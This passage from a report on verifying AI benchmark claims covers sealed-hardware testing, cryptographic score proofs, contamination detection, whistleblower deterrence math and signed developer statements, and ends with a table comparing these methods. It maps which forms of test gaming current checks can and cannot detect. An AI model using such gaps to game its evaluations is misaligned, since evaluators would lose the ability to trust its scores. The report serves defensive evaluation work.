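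This would make a semi-private test of a closed model private. If the model's tools and other software also run inside the sealed area, the signed report covers them, so the company can't secretly add a custom harness.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the report depends partly on the manufacturer's system for confirming signatures. Large cloud companies already rent out sealed environments, and recent Nvidia chips have a confidential mode. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the industry group MLCommons has supported tests of encrypted medical imaging models in Google's sealed environment. A leading language model is far larger than those models, and its company would have to agree to run it this way.

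Cryptographic proofs are an alternative that needs no special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer could prove its model's score on a private benchmark without revealing the model or the questions. But if the developer runs the calculation itself, it needs the questions, so this method hides them only from the public.

### Beyond the test questions

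Most detection methods look for signs that a model has seen particular questions. None of the methods described above can show from a closed model's answers alone that it has practiced on similar questions.

Two methods are partial exceptions, but they need more access. CoDeC fails to separate seen from unseen parts of a dataset, which suggests that it responds to a model's familiarity with a kind of text. That is closer to what a designer wants to know about a task family, but CoDeC requires word probabilities, and nobody has shown that it can measure how much a model has practiced. The equal-practice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gives stronger evidence of earlier practice, but its result is an average over many models that the researchers could fine-tune, so it can't show whether a particular closed model had practiced.

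Designers' intentions leave even less evidence in the model, and only the company's records and employees could show what they were.

### Deterring what nobody can detect

Imperfect detection may be enough to deter lying. Choi and colleagues assume that a dishonest developer will lie only if it is unlikely to get caught. Suppose a false claim to have reached a milestone would earn a company $5 million, and exposure would cost it $200 million in lost customers and legal penalties. Lying would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below 5/200, or 2.5%.

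Employees could make exposure much more likely than that. Training a leading model takes many people, and some of them would know about a deliberate effort to beat a test. If 50 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Amateur checks add to the risk of exposure. Willison (2026), for example, mentions occasionally trying new models on other animals and vehicles.

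This argument works well for outright cheating, but less well for the preparation that is hardest to detect, because most people see nothing wrong with it. An employee has no reason to report that the company bought 1,000 puzzle games to improve its model's planning, and customers won't leave because of it. Google openly trains its models to draw SVG pictures and faces no penalty. Deterrence also can't prevent accidental contamination, because nobody decides to cause it.

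A milestone's author can also deter practice on the task family by defining that practice precisely and requiring a signed statement about it. An employee who knew the statement was false would then have something definite to report. The statement also gives an auditor specific claims to check, so a signed statement and an audit work better together than either alone.

| Method | Model has seen the test items | Model practiced on the task family | Custom harness | Designers knew the test | Cost and maturity |
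|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Weak evidence | No | No | No | Almost free, in use since 2022 |
| Asking the model to recite answers | Strong evidence when it succeeds | No | No | No | Cheap, works on closed models |
| Membership inference and the ordering test | Sometimes | No | No | No | Cheap to moderate, usually requires word probabilities |
| Detecting reinforcement learning data | Weak evidence | No | No | No | Early research on small open models |
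| Comparison with neighboring tasks | Large effects only | No | No | No | From about $80, works on closed models |
| Equal practice for every model | No | Yes, on average over many models | No | No | Moderate, requires permission to fine-tune |
| Public summaries required by law | No | Hardly | No | No | In force, little detail |
| Signed statement | If true | If true | If true | If true | Almost free, rarely specific today |
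| Auditor with verified training data | Usually, but a few items could escape | Yes, if the amount is large | No | Only with access to internal records | From 1.3% of training computation, tested on small models |
| Secure hardware | Only prevents leaks during the test | No | Yes, if everything runs inside | No | Equipment on sale, early trials |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly | Possibly, if a rule forbids it | Possibly | Possibly | Unpredictable |
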